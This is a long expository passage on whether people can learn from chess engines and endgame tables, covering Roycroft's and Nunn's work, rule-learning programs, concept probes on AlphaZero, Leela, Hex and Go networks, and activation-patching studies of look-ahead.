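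Thompson had built the table at the suggestion of John Roycroft, a British endgame specialist who edited the magazine *EG*. Roycroft, a strong player but not a master, had already learned to win with a rook against a knight so well that he played perfectly when researchers tested him against a table. In October 1984 he set out to do the same with the two bishops. His paper *Expert Against Oracle* (1988) describes two tests, one after he had prepared with minimal access to the table and one after unlimited access. For any position, he could look up all the best moves and the number of moves still to go.

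He did not succeed in mastering the whole ending. Michie and Hayes-Michie credit him with "at least partial mastery", and his own description of a longest win gives an idea of which parts he understood. He divided it into five phases:

1. White frees a trapped king or bishop, which may take a dozen moves.
2. Black retreats from the centre and sets up the fortress, after about 14 moves.
3. White spends about eight moves reaching one of only four positions that force the black king out for good.
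4. Black runs for freedom and tries to rebuild the fortress, for more than 20 moves.
5. Black loses the knight, in about 12 moves.

Most of these phases give a player something to aim for. In the fourth, White has to keep Black from rebuilding the fortress, but Roycroft could not explain how. He wrote that no textbook contained this play, and that it was "characterised at times by excruciating slowness and mystery". A pupil with his notes would know how to break the fortress but would have no guidance for the next 20 moves, in an ending with no moves to spare.

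Roycroft was only one pupil, and a grandmaster might have got further. But he had more time and motivation than almost anyone, and he could query the table as often as he liked. The Go professionals who improved with open-source engines had the same freedom, so unlimited queries are not enough for every kind of position. The ending also prompted Michie and Bratko (1987) to write about knowledge synthesis, the idea that a machine might produce the missing concepts itself.

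### Thirteen masters and a 71-move win

Michie and Hayes-Michie then turned to queen against two bishops, which they expected to be even harder. Roycroft sent a perfectly played 71-move win to 13 masters, including the grandmasters Jan Timman, Jon Speelman and John Nunn, and invited them to describe its main features in their own words. Only three replied, all anonymously.

The three masters disagreed about how the win was organised. One saw no special phases, only recurring features such as sudden long queen moves. Another saw 10 moves to free the white king, 33 to squeeze the defenders and 28 to drive them towards a corner, "like a dog sending sheep into a pen". The third put the breaks between phases at moves 5, 24 and 60. All three were looking at the same moves, so at least some of these phases must have come from the masters rather than from the play.

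The master who chose moves 5, 24 and 60 suspected as much. He wrote that people "invent" phases when they translate such play for humans, and wondered whether the phases were real. Every manoeuvre he had noted was already known, but he couldn't find a pattern that would help a player choose them in the right order, and he suspected that there wasn't one. If he was right, the table's advantage over people lay in how it combined familiar ideas, and he couldn't put that into words.

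He did think players would benefit from knowing the result. In the table, the queen wins unless Black reaches one defensive position, or perhaps a few related ones. A player who knows this will try to win where he might once have agreed to a draw. This is easy to pass on because it is a single fact, but it doesn't help the player find the moves.

### What Nunn did differently

Nunn later wrote three books based on endgame tables, on rook endings (1992), pawnless endings (1994) and minor-piece endings (1995). They give guidance that players can use at the board. Nunn (1993) describes how an author can use the tables to check and correct existing theory, analyse endings from real games, or explore an ending interactively to extend what is known about it. Mutual zugzwangs are useful landmarks in such exploration. In these positions, whoever has to move does worse than if it were the other side's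 turn, so they show where a single tempo matters.

The most important difference from Roycroft's task was probably that Nunn had existing theory to start from. Players had studied rook endings for centuries and had standard positions, names and rules of thumb for them. Nunn could use the table to find where this theory was wrong and then explain the exceptions. Roycroft had little theory to correct beyond the fortress, so he had to invent the concepts as well. It also helps that rook endings are common and often depend on one critical decision, which an author can explain without accounting for 60 consecutive moves.

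Nunn (2013) used seven-piece tables to revisit positions from *Rook Endings* by Levenfish and Smyslov, in which a rook and two pawns face a rook and one pawn. He found that counter-intuitive ideas were relatively common in these familiar endings and that even experts overlooked some of them. A grandmaster can clearly extract such ideas from the tables and explain them. The books are weaker evidence that readers learn the ideas, because they don't compare how readers play before and after studying them.

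### Goals for the bishop-and-knight mate

In *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2010), Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko divided the work between a chess expert and a program. They studied the mate with bishop and knight against a bare king. White can force mate only in a corner of the bishop's colour, so the defender heads for a corner of the other colour.

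They used argument-based machine learning, in which an expert explains selected examples and a program learns rules consistent with those explanations.

1. The expert supplies features that a player can see on the board, such as how far the black king is from the edge.
2. The program finds a position that its current rules handle badly and shows it to the expert.
3. The expert names a goal for White, such as blocking the black king's way to the wrong corner, and explains why it makes sense here.
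4. The program generalises his explanation into a rule, and a short search checks whether White can reach the goal against any defence.
5. The program uses the table to look for positions where reaching the goal brings mate no closer. The expert sees these counterexamples and revises his explanation.

The steps repeat until the program finds no further serious problems. The result is an ordered list of goals. A student checkmates if he can. Otherwise, he works down the list to the first goal he can reach in a few moves, such as shrinking the area open to the black king or bringing up his own king.

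The expert supplied all the concepts, and the program and the table revealed the gaps in his account of them. People are bad at finding such gaps, since an expert rarely notices the exceptions he handles by instinct. Chess teachers then reviewed the instructions and judged them suitable for teaching. Their opinion is useful, but it doesn't show whether people can learn from the instructions.

This ending also leaves room for imprecise play. Perfect play takes at most 33 moves, so a student can waste 17 and still give mate before the opponent can claim a draw under the fifty-move rule. In the longest wins with two bishops against a knight, even perfect play takes more than 50 moves.

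### Machines that write the rules

Inductive logic programming removes more of the expert's work. The program takes positive and negative examples and some background facts, then searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe one such program, Stephen Muggleton's CIGOL, which could also invent intermediate concepts.

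They tried CIGOL on an easy problem, recognising illegal positions with king and rook against king. The user entered two positions in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other, on c4 and d5 and then on c5 and d6. CIGOL first proposed that all positions with the kings on those two files and the rook on h1 were illegal, which the user rejected. It then proposed a new relation, labelled p39, that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and the user named it "adjacent" when prompted.

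CIGOL had grouped the numbers, but a person had to recognise the group as the concept "adjacent", which was easy because everyone already knows what that means. The demonstration was far from achieving one of the project's aims, which was to teach experts concepts for endings that no human could master.

Muggleton's group later tested the teaching step in the first experiment to meet Michie's ultra-strong standard. They disguised the relation "grandparent" as a problem in fictitious chemistry and gave it to 43 students. Of the 22 who first tried to work out the rule from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven before reading the machine's rules and 5.24 afterwards. Practice alone can't explain the improvement, because the 21 students who went straight to the rules averaged 4.33. However, the rule was short, and the students already had a background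 in logic.

Muggleton also worked with Ai on the game experiment that found both benefits and harm. Their program had learned to win noughts and crosses. Most adults already play that game well, and three trials with the ordinary version showed no consistent effect, so the researchers disguised it as the Island Game. Players take turns occupying nine territories, and win by holding all three territories on an island or three with the same resource. The winning sets match the lines in noughts and crosses exactly.

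The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores on a first test. They all practised on nine positions and saw which move was right. Half of them also saw the program's explanations, in words and pictures. Everyone then took a second test.

| Positions | What the rule requires | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | No clear difference |
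| Win in two moves | Make two pairs while the opponent has none | Better (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, then reach a win in two after the opponent's reply | Worse (p = 0.005) |

A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. A player with two pairs wins because the opponent can block only one. This rule lets the player count pairs instead of looking ahead. The rule for a win in one doesn't save any work, because the player would have looked for a line to complete anyway.

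The rule for a win in three takes seven clauses when written out in full. From the participants' written explanations, the researchers estimated that the online group could handle about two clauses and a small group of students about four. They express the first limit of their "cognitive window" as the number of possible rules among which a learner must search:

B = mⁿ · p^((1+j)n)

Here n is the number of clauses, m the number of templates for a clause, p the number of basic terms and j the largest number of conditions in a clause. With the study's values (m = 4, p = 2, j = 2), four clauses allow about a million rules and seven allow about 34 billion. The second limit is that applying the rule must take less effort than solving the problem directly.

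The researchers attribute the harm to rules that people had only partly learned. This is plausible, since someone who remembers "make a pair" but forgets what has to follow will confidently make the wrong pair. However, the researchers used the same experiments to estimate the limit on clauses and to confirm it, and only one rule exceeded that limit. That rule was also the hardest to win with, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate. The comparison among students was too small to settle the question, because it included only nine students, two of whom had learned without explanations.

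One way around the limit is to teach a long rule in parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, found that people understood more when they learned concepts in order of increasing complexity. For some pairs of tasks, explanations of the first also helped people learn the second. Teaching in parts works only if the parts make sense on their own, and Roycroft could not find such parts in his fourth phase.

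### Short rules for ordinary chess

Chess tactics seem well suited to this approach because players already learn them as short patterns, such as forks and pins. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2022) took seven patterns learned by PAL, an older logic-learning program, and turned each into a rule that suggests moves. It tested the rules on 325,830 positions from 5,000 online games.

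They measured how much worse each suggestion was than an engine's best move, then added up the errors for up to three suggestions, giving later ones less weight. The two reference engines were Stockfish 14 and Maia, a network trained to play like a human, in a version that imitates beginners. Both looked only one half-move ahead. Lower scores are better, but the two engines' scores are not on the same scale.

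| Rule | Share of positions where it applies | Error by Stockfish | Error by Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten a piece | 96% | 379 | 9.2 |
| Give check | 45% | 549 | 4.0 |
| Fork king and piece | 32% | 676 | 4.7 |
| Discovered check | about 0% | 339 | 18.6 |
| Discovered threat | 96% | 376 | 1.2 |
| Skewer | 22% | 748 | 5.4 |
| Pin | 79% | 526 | 4.9 |
| Random legal move | 100% | 328 | 8.3 |

All seven rules did worse than random moves by Stockfish's evaluation, but five did better by Maia's, from which Krishnan and Martens conclude that the rules resemble a beginner's play. The comparison with random moves may make the rules look worse than they are. The random baseline seems to have made one suggestion per position, and adding up three errors instead of one can more than double the total. Forks and skewers are also possible mainly in sharp positions, where any mistake does more damage.

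Such rules play badly because they leave out exceptions. A fork is a good move only if the opponent can't simply take the forking piece, but the rule doesn't include that condition. Adding it would make the rule more accurate but longer. The piece might also have a defender, the opponent might answer with a check, or there might be a better move, and each exception needs another clause. Strong players handle these exceptions by calculating, so they can keep the pattern short. More recently, researchers have had language models write such patterns as short programs.

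### When no short rule exists

Some perfect play reduces to a rule that is easy to remember. When a pawn runs to promote far from its own king, the defending king can catch it if able to step into an imaginary square drawn on the board, with one side running from the pawn to where it promotes. This rule replaces many table entries, although it needs a correction for a pawn that can still advance two squares.

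Some endings may have no such rule. There are 2^N ways to fill in a table of N positions, each either a win or not. For queen against two bishops, N is about 30 million for each side to move. A hundred-word rule takes at most a few thousand bits, so there are fewer than 2^10,000 such rules, and almost all possible tables have no exact rule of that length.

Real tables are not arbitrary, however, because the rules of chess and the instruction to work backward from checkmate describe every one of them briefly and exactly. A person can memorise that description and still be unable to use it, because applying it means working through millions of positions. Players therefore need rules that are short and that they can apply in their heads within a few minutes.

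People can accept less accuracy, as Guid's group did by accepting slower wins. How much this helps depends on the ending and how often its exceptions come up. Knowing when to stop looking for a rule is also hard. Roycroft's fourth phase may have no usable rule, or it may have one that no one has found. Ai's team leaves open how anyone could establish that a piece of knowledge can't be explained.

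## Finding known human concepts inside the network

John Roycroft had a complete table of perfect moves but could not find the concepts to describe all of them. A neural network may be a better place to look for concepts, because it must compress what it has learned about millions of positions into a limited set of numbers, and some of those numbers may correspond to concepts. Researchers started with concepts that chess players already have. McGrath and colleagues justified this choice by arguing that further study would be unlikely to yield much if nothing inside AlphaZero matched human concepts.

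### How a probe works

A probe is a simple model that predicts a human concept from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing one position. Building a probe takes five steps.

1. Define the concept as a function c that gives a number for every position. For the bishop pair, c is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.
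2. Compute c for a large collection of positions.
3. Feed the same positions to the network and record the activations z at one layer.
4. Find the weighted sum of those activations that comes closest to c, without changing the network.
5. Check how well this sum predicts c in positions that played no part in step 4.

If the concept has a range of values, the prediction is g(z) = w·z + b, where w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept it is g(z) = σ(w·z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) squeezes the result between 0 and 1. Step 4 chooses w and b to minimise

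average of (g(z) − c)² + λ·Σ|wᵢ|

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights and drives most of them to zero, so the probe relies on only a few activations. Each of the 20 layers in AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations, so without the penalty a probe could easily fit coincidences in the data.

Suppose a layer had only two activations: z₁, which is 1 when the player has a light-squared bishop and 0 otherwise, and z₂, which does the same for a dark-squared bishop. The probe σ(4z₁ + 4z₂ − 6) gives 0.88 with both bishops, 0.12 with one and less than 0.01 with neither. If we count outputs above 0.5 as a yes, the probe detects the bishop pair every time.

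If the concept is instead "exactly one of the two bishops", the same two activations still determine the answer, but a weighted sum can get at most three of the four cases right. To get all four, it would have to be high for either bishop alone and low for both or neither, which is impossible. A low score may therefore mean that the layer contains the concept in a form that a linear probe can't read.

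A high probe score can also mislead, because the board itself already contains all the information about the position, and a network can only make a concept easier to read. The score means little until we compare it with the scores of probes on the raw input and on an untrained network. McGrath and colleagues made both comparisons. They also fitted probes to random labels, and those probes scored zero.

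### What AlphaZero's network contains

In a study published in 2022, McGrath and colleagues sampled 100,000 human games from the ChessBase archive. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on separate ones, 30,000 for most concepts. Some of the concepts came from the handwritten evaluation function of Stockfish 8. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and doubled pawns. They repeated the procedure for every layer and for many versions of the network saved during training, then plotted which concepts the probes could detect at each layer and stage of training.

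McGrath and colleagues scored graded concepts by r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. Probes could read piece counts, a simple concept, at every layer even before training, because the input lists the pieces, so this result is not evidence of what AlphaZero learned. Stockfish 8's total evaluation is far more complex, and probes could barely predict it early in training. After 64,000 training steps, r² was above 0.75 from the tenth layer on, meaning that a weighted sum of AlphaZero's activations accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's evaluation, a formula AlphaZero had never encountered.

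Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, and their accuracy rose all the way through the network. So the network looks at least a little way ahead before the tree search begins. Other concepts were hard to detect anywhere in the network, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. Many of these concepts involved pawns, and the researchers suggest that the penalty on the probes' weights may be part of the reason, since a probe needs many activations to detect a concept spread over many pawns.

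The findings can be reproduced without access to DeepMind's network. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) repeated the concept detection on open-source Leela networks with the same architecture and reported comparable results.

### The order in which concepts appeared

McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's value output from human concepts and tracked how each concept's weight changed during training. Material (the total worth of the pieces) and space had a measurable effect after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility had a measurable effect only after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially from step 32,000 onward. The relative values of the pieces settled near those that beginners learn from books.

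Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, found a similar order of learning when he examined games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He did this before seeing the other results. The version at 16,000 training steps misjudged material in complicated exchanges, while the one at 32,000 evaluated it well. The version at 64,000 was better at judging king safety, and the one at 128,000 accurately predicted which attacks would succeed, so it could accept a sacrifice, defend and keep the extra material.

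Kramnik also thought that tactical skill came before positional skill. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had the versions play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. Both differences are in the direction Kramnik expected, but they are small.

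A second training run produced much the same pattern of concepts but different opening moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, Black has two main replies that many players consider equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two strongly preferred the alternative. Someone who studied only one of these networks might have concluded that the other reply was worse. An engine's strong preference is therefore weak evidence of knowledge for a pupil unless the same preference appears after retraining.

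### Patterns that nobody could name

Every probe needs a concept someone has already defined. As a first step beyond this, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels. Each layer has 256 activations per square of the board, which the method approximates as a sum of 36 recurring patterns, called factors, each with a weight of zero or more. This gave 720 factors across all layers. The researchers displayed each factor's weights on a chessboard to see where it was active.

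The researchers could interpret some of the factors. One factor marked squares that a player's pieces could reach along diagonals, and in the first layer it covered moves of up to three squares. Each layer combines information only from nearby squares, so the network needs several layers to follow a bishop across the board. Another factor, in the third layer, counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square.

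Most factors in the later layers, which are closest to the choice of a move, remained unexplained. Accuracy for many human concepts also levelled off around the tenth layer, so what the network computes after that is largely outside the list of concepts. Some of it could be knowledge that people lack, but the researchers also mention more ordinary explanations, such as the wrong number of factors or activations that no longer line up with squares. Schut's group later used a different method to extract concept vectors without human labels.

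### Hex, Go and Stockfish

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board, and each tries to connect their own two edges. The game makes it easy to test whether an engine can use a concept as well as represent it. In a "bridge", for example, two stones have two empty cells between them, and if the opponent takes one, the player connects through the other. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) generated 2,500 boards for each of nine such patterns, some with the pattern and some without. The researchers fitted probes to an AlphaZero-type network and subtracted from their accuracy the accuracy of probes on boards with shuffled cells, which contain the same information but make no sense as Hex.

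The researchers then built positions that the engine could win only by using the pattern correctly. By the end of training, it could win with all the patterns that help a player connect. During training, its play improved before the probes' accuracy did, which suggests that the tree search found the patterns first and the network learned them afterwards.

The engine did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter which player fills them. Even after training, it wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. Human players learn to avoid dead cells, but an engine that is already winning loses nothing by filling one. Evidently, a concept can be true and useful to people without being important to a very strong engine.

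*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) collected about 10,000 Go games with comments by volunteer reviewers and fitted probes to predict which Go terms a comment would contain. A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a position whose comment has the term above one whose comment doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.91 for "pincer", a simple pattern near the corner, but only 0.58 for "force". Terms from comments averaged about 0.7 and were easiest to read in later layers, while patterns that a program could detect on the board averaged 0.96 to 0.98 and were easiest to read in early layers.

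Tomlin and colleagues ran these experiments on two networks. One had learned by imitating human games and played at a good amateur level. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by reinforcement and was far stronger. The two networks' scores for different words had a correlation of 0.97, and ELF OpenGo scored only slightly higher on most terms. The probes for human vocabulary therefore barely detected whatever made ELF OpenGo so much better at Go.

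Stockfish 14.1 still contained both its handwritten evaluation and its neural one, so human concepts can be compared directly with what replaced them. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) tried to predict the network's evaluation from the handwritten concepts. They report that the concepts explain less than half of its variation, although the individual contributions they list add up to about three quarters. King safety mattered much less in the network's evaluation than in the handwritten one.

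Stockfish's network does account for king safety, however. The researchers found that in positions where the two evaluations disagreed about who was clearly better, the handwritten one often exaggerated the danger of a single check or attack by a rook or queen, while the network evaluated such attacks more realistically. The network seems to have learned a better way to assess king safety than the one people had programmed. A chess teacher would like to know how it does this, but a probe for the handwritten formula can only show that the two methods differ.

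### Chess with a shuffled start

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, October 2025) examined a different kind of chess engine. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters, and it plays at about 2750 Elo without search. In its early layers, the best probes recognised concepts such as knight outposts with 80–85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had dropped to 50–65%, when guessing would score 50%.

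They also tested the network on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. The network plays it much worse, closer to amateur level. Strong players labelled 240 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The results for two types of linear probe, averaged over the six concepts, were as follows.

| Probe fitted on | Tested on | Sparse vector | Logistic regression |
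|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | Standard chess | 82% | 77% |
| Standard chess | Chess960 | 74% | 69% |
| Both | Both | 83% | 75% |
| Chess960 | Chess960 | 72% | 65% |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts. They describe the drop in the probes' performance in Chess960 as 10–20%, but the drops for individual concepts in their results range from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points. The probes kept most of their ability, so the network must represent something more general than standard openings.

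Memorisation could explain the drop, but the Chess960 positions, which came from a new collection with new labels, may also be harder to classify. Probes fitted on Chess960 did no better on those positions (last row of the table), which is consistent with this explanation, but they also had very few examples to learn from. Probes for AlphaZero had at least 50,000 positions each, while the whole standard test suite in this study has 1,500.

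The decline in later layers also has more than one possible explanation. The researchers describe it as a drift towards "alien" representations and present it as evidence that networks become less human as they get better at chess. But the layers of one network are successive steps in a single calculation, so comparing early and late layers is not the same as comparing weaker and stronger players. A network may well drop a concept after using it to narrow down the moves.

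A probe can also become less accurate while the information is still there. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) trained a small network to compress a description of the board from 768 numbers into 32 and then restore it. During training, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at telling whether White had a queen, even as the restored boards became almost perfect, so the 32 numbers must still have contained that information. A probe that was itself a small neural network gave a more accurate measure of what they contained.

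AlphaZero's training provides better evidence of a drift away from human concepts. McGrath and colleagues found that its activations matched Stockfish 8's score for threats more closely at first, then less closely as AlphaZero grew stronger still. This is roughly what Chris Olah had guessed would happen beyond human level. However, Stockfish's score is only one formula for threats, and AlphaZero may have moved away from that formula without moving away from the human idea.

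### Readable but perhaps not used

A network can represent a concept without using it to choose moves. Testing this by editing positions is hard because changing one chess concept often changes another. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen so that the opponent can no longer capture it also puts the king in check.

Pálsson and Björnsson got around this by retraining Stockfish's network without certain positions. To hide the value of the bishop pair, for example, they removed every training position in which only one side had it. They then played 9,000 games between each restricted network and the normal one. The loss in strength shows how much the concept had contributed to the network's play.

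| Advantage or feature hidden in training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Queen | 31.6 |
| Bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Rook pair | 11.7 |
| Knight pair | 10.0 |
| Bishops of opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

Probes could detect the bishop pair and the knight pair about equally well in the normal network, although the bishop pair was worth twice as much. For the less important concepts, probes did nearly as well on a network whose training had never included the concept. Much of what they detected must have come from the input or related features, not from anything the network had learned about that concept.

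Across the six concepts, the accuracy of linear probes had a correlation of 0.69 with Elo loss, which could easily be chance with so few cases. The researchers found a stronger correlation with Elo loss, 0.92, when they measured how much a neural-network probe's accuracy fell after they hid the concept. This answers much of the objection, but it requires retraining the network for every concept, and hiding one concept may remove others that occur with it. Later studies of chess networks have instead altered the activations to see whether the engine's move changes.

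### What the labels leave out

Probes also depend on people's labels. In the Go study, Tomlin and colleagues included everyday words as a control, and the word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89 on the two networks, higher than most Go terms. Neither network has a special concept for that word. Reviewers presumably use it in particular kinds of position, which the probes can recognise. A probe for a real chess concept could also succeed by recognising the kinds of position where the label is used, and testing it on new positions from the same source wouldn't reveal the mistake. Boards that researchers generate themselves, as in Hex, reduce this risk but may not resemble positions that occur in play.

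The part of an engine's knowledge that the listed human concepts fail to explain may include new ideas, but it also includes old ones that nobody put on the list or that combine in ways a weighted sum can't capture. McGrath and colleagues examined the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's search plays such exchanges out, so its evaluation function can ignore them, while AlphaZero's network has to take them into account. Where Stockfish's own network differed from the handwritten evaluation, the positions often involved forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, all of which players know well.

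Even a perfect probe for a human concept can only find what humans already know. That could still help a player who hasn't learned the concept yet, but none of these studies involved teaching anyone.

Familiar concepts also explain little about individual moves. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tests a commentary system that ranks 21 concept probes on a Leela network and bases its comment on the top five. The researchers converted the comments into short programs and scored how well these generalised. The system scored 0.051, compared with 0.031 for a baseline and 0.296 for motifs that did not come from a fixed list. The conversion may have lowered the system's score, since a comment scored zero if no working program preserved its meaning. But its explanation for one knight move to the centre, in a 1980 game between Karpov and Ermenkov, was that the knight was now in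 the centre, which is equally true of many bad moves.

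## Tracing how a chess network computes its move

To test whether a network uses the information that probes find in it, researchers change one part of the network while it processes a position and see how this affects its choice of move. If the best move becomes much less likely when they remove a component, that component was helping to produce it. By repeating this for many components, they can trace how the network gets from the position to its move.

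Most of these studies examine Leela's policy network without tree search. The versions they use are transformers that keep separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads move information between squares. Researchers can therefore locate information by square as well as by layer. Without search, the network is very strong but not clearly superhuman. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports a rating above 2600 on Lichess, an online platform whose ratings tend to be higher than official ones.

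### Swapping activations between positions

In one puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White checks with the knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers used a method called activation patching to show which activations lead the network to the knight move.

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the best move.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, so that a different move becomes best. Run the network again and save its activations.
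3. Run the original puzzle once more, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with the saved ones.
4. Let the network finish, and measure how far the probability of the best move has fallen.
5. Repeat for every square and every layer.

If p is the probability before the swap and p′ the probability after it, the effect is

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p′ / (1 − p′))

This is the fall in the log odds of the move. For example, a fall of 1.88 lowers a probability from 50% to 13%.

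If the change in step 2 makes the two positions too different, almost any swap will alter the move and the results will mean little. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the choice of a smaller, weaker version of the network. They also kept only puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker version didn't, which left about 22,500 of the original 900,000.

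In the example, the most important square in the early layers was the one where the two positions differed, as expected. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook would land on White's next turn, and in the late layers it was g6, where the knight would land on the current move. The same pattern held across the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's next move would land lowered the log odds of the current move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55.

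Jenner and colleagues then looked for the heads that carry this information. One head in layer 12 often moves it from the square of the later move to the square of the current one. The number that controls this transfer is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. When they set it to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Other heads follow the moves of one kind of piece, such as a knight or a rook, and seem to help calculate what that piece could do after the later move. A probe predicted the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

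Probes had already detected mate threats in AlphaZero's network, but Leela's network looks further ahead, to the player's own next move. A move that looks like intuition may therefore come from a short calculation, which would leave a player with no pattern to learn. But the researchers chose puzzles that seemed to require looking ahead, so their results don't show how much the network does this in ordinary positions.

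In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these experiments to longer lines. Counting each side's moves separately, he found clear effects from the fifth move of the solution and weak ones from the seventh, which seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle. For example, the head in layer 12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active when it didn't.

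He also studied 609 puzzles in which the network rated two first moves about equally. When he patched the square of a later move in one line, the first move of the other line often became more likely. This suggests that the network compares the two lines, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested. Cruz concedes that he can't tell real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Neither study involved human learners. In a post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner called the results scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety".

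### When the network finds the move and drops it

A mechanism can work perfectly without deciding the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) obtained a move from every layer of Leela's network by sending the layer's activations straight to the output stage, skipping the later layers. In a tournament between the resulting players, the one that stopped after the sixth of the 15 layers was rated 993, the one that stopped after the eleventh 1,082, the one that stopped after the fourteenth 1,670, and the complete network 2,268.

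The right move often appeared in a middle layer but was gone by the end. The researchers collected 8,648 puzzles where this happened, including some where the network dropped an immediate checkmate. When they repeated the patching experiments on these puzzles, the look-ahead seemed to work normally. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead.

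Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations in the second-to-last layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made the network solve 519 that it had previously missed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. Puzzles reward sacrifices far more often than ordinary games do, so this caution is probably sensible most of the time.

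Someone who had traced only the look-ahead in these positions would have wrongly predicted the sacrifice. So even an accurate account of one mechanism may not be enough to predict what the network does.

The study also found that this network undervalues sacrifices when it plays without search. An overseer might therefore check its quiet moves more carefully, although the researchers didn't test whether this helps. Tracing may not be necessary to catch the errors. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own value output was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. A person could find most of the errors by checking the network's choice against its value output, though this might also raise false alarms.

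### Splitting activations into features

Patching a whole square shows where information is but not what it means. Single activations are also hard to interpret, because a layer represents more patterns than it has activations, and each activation contributes to several patterns. Dictionary methods rewrite the activations as a combination of features, using many more features than there are activations but with only a few active at once. Researchers hope each feature will have one meaning.

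Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, did this for all 15 layers of BT4, a newer version of Leela's network. In each layer, attention heads first move information between squares, and a second block then processes each square separately. The researchers trained a transcoder to imitate the second block:

z = the 30 largest entries of W·x + b, with all other entries set to zero

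ŷ = V·z + c

Here x holds the activations that enter the block for one square, ŷ approximates the block's output, and z holds the strengths of 16,384 features. W, V, b and c are learned. Each column of V shows what one feature contributes to the output. A similar method splits the attention heads into another 16,384 features per layer and also shows which squares each feature's information came from.

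A transcoder only approximates the original block. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the substitutes accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the original parts' output, so the features could miss much of it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that even an accurate transcoder may get its results by a shortcut that the original network doesn't use. One proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the original's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input. Lin and colleagues tested their features by adding them to or removing them from the original network. This can show that a feature affects the move, but not that they have named it correctly.

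To check the feature names, they wrote a chess rule for each of 21 features and compared it with the squares where the feature was active. Precision is the share of those squares where the rule holds. Recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule where the feature is also active. Some of the results follow.

| Rule for the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
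| Square the player's bishop can reach (layer 8) | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Piece the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square an enemy rook protects along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Starting square of the network's preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% |

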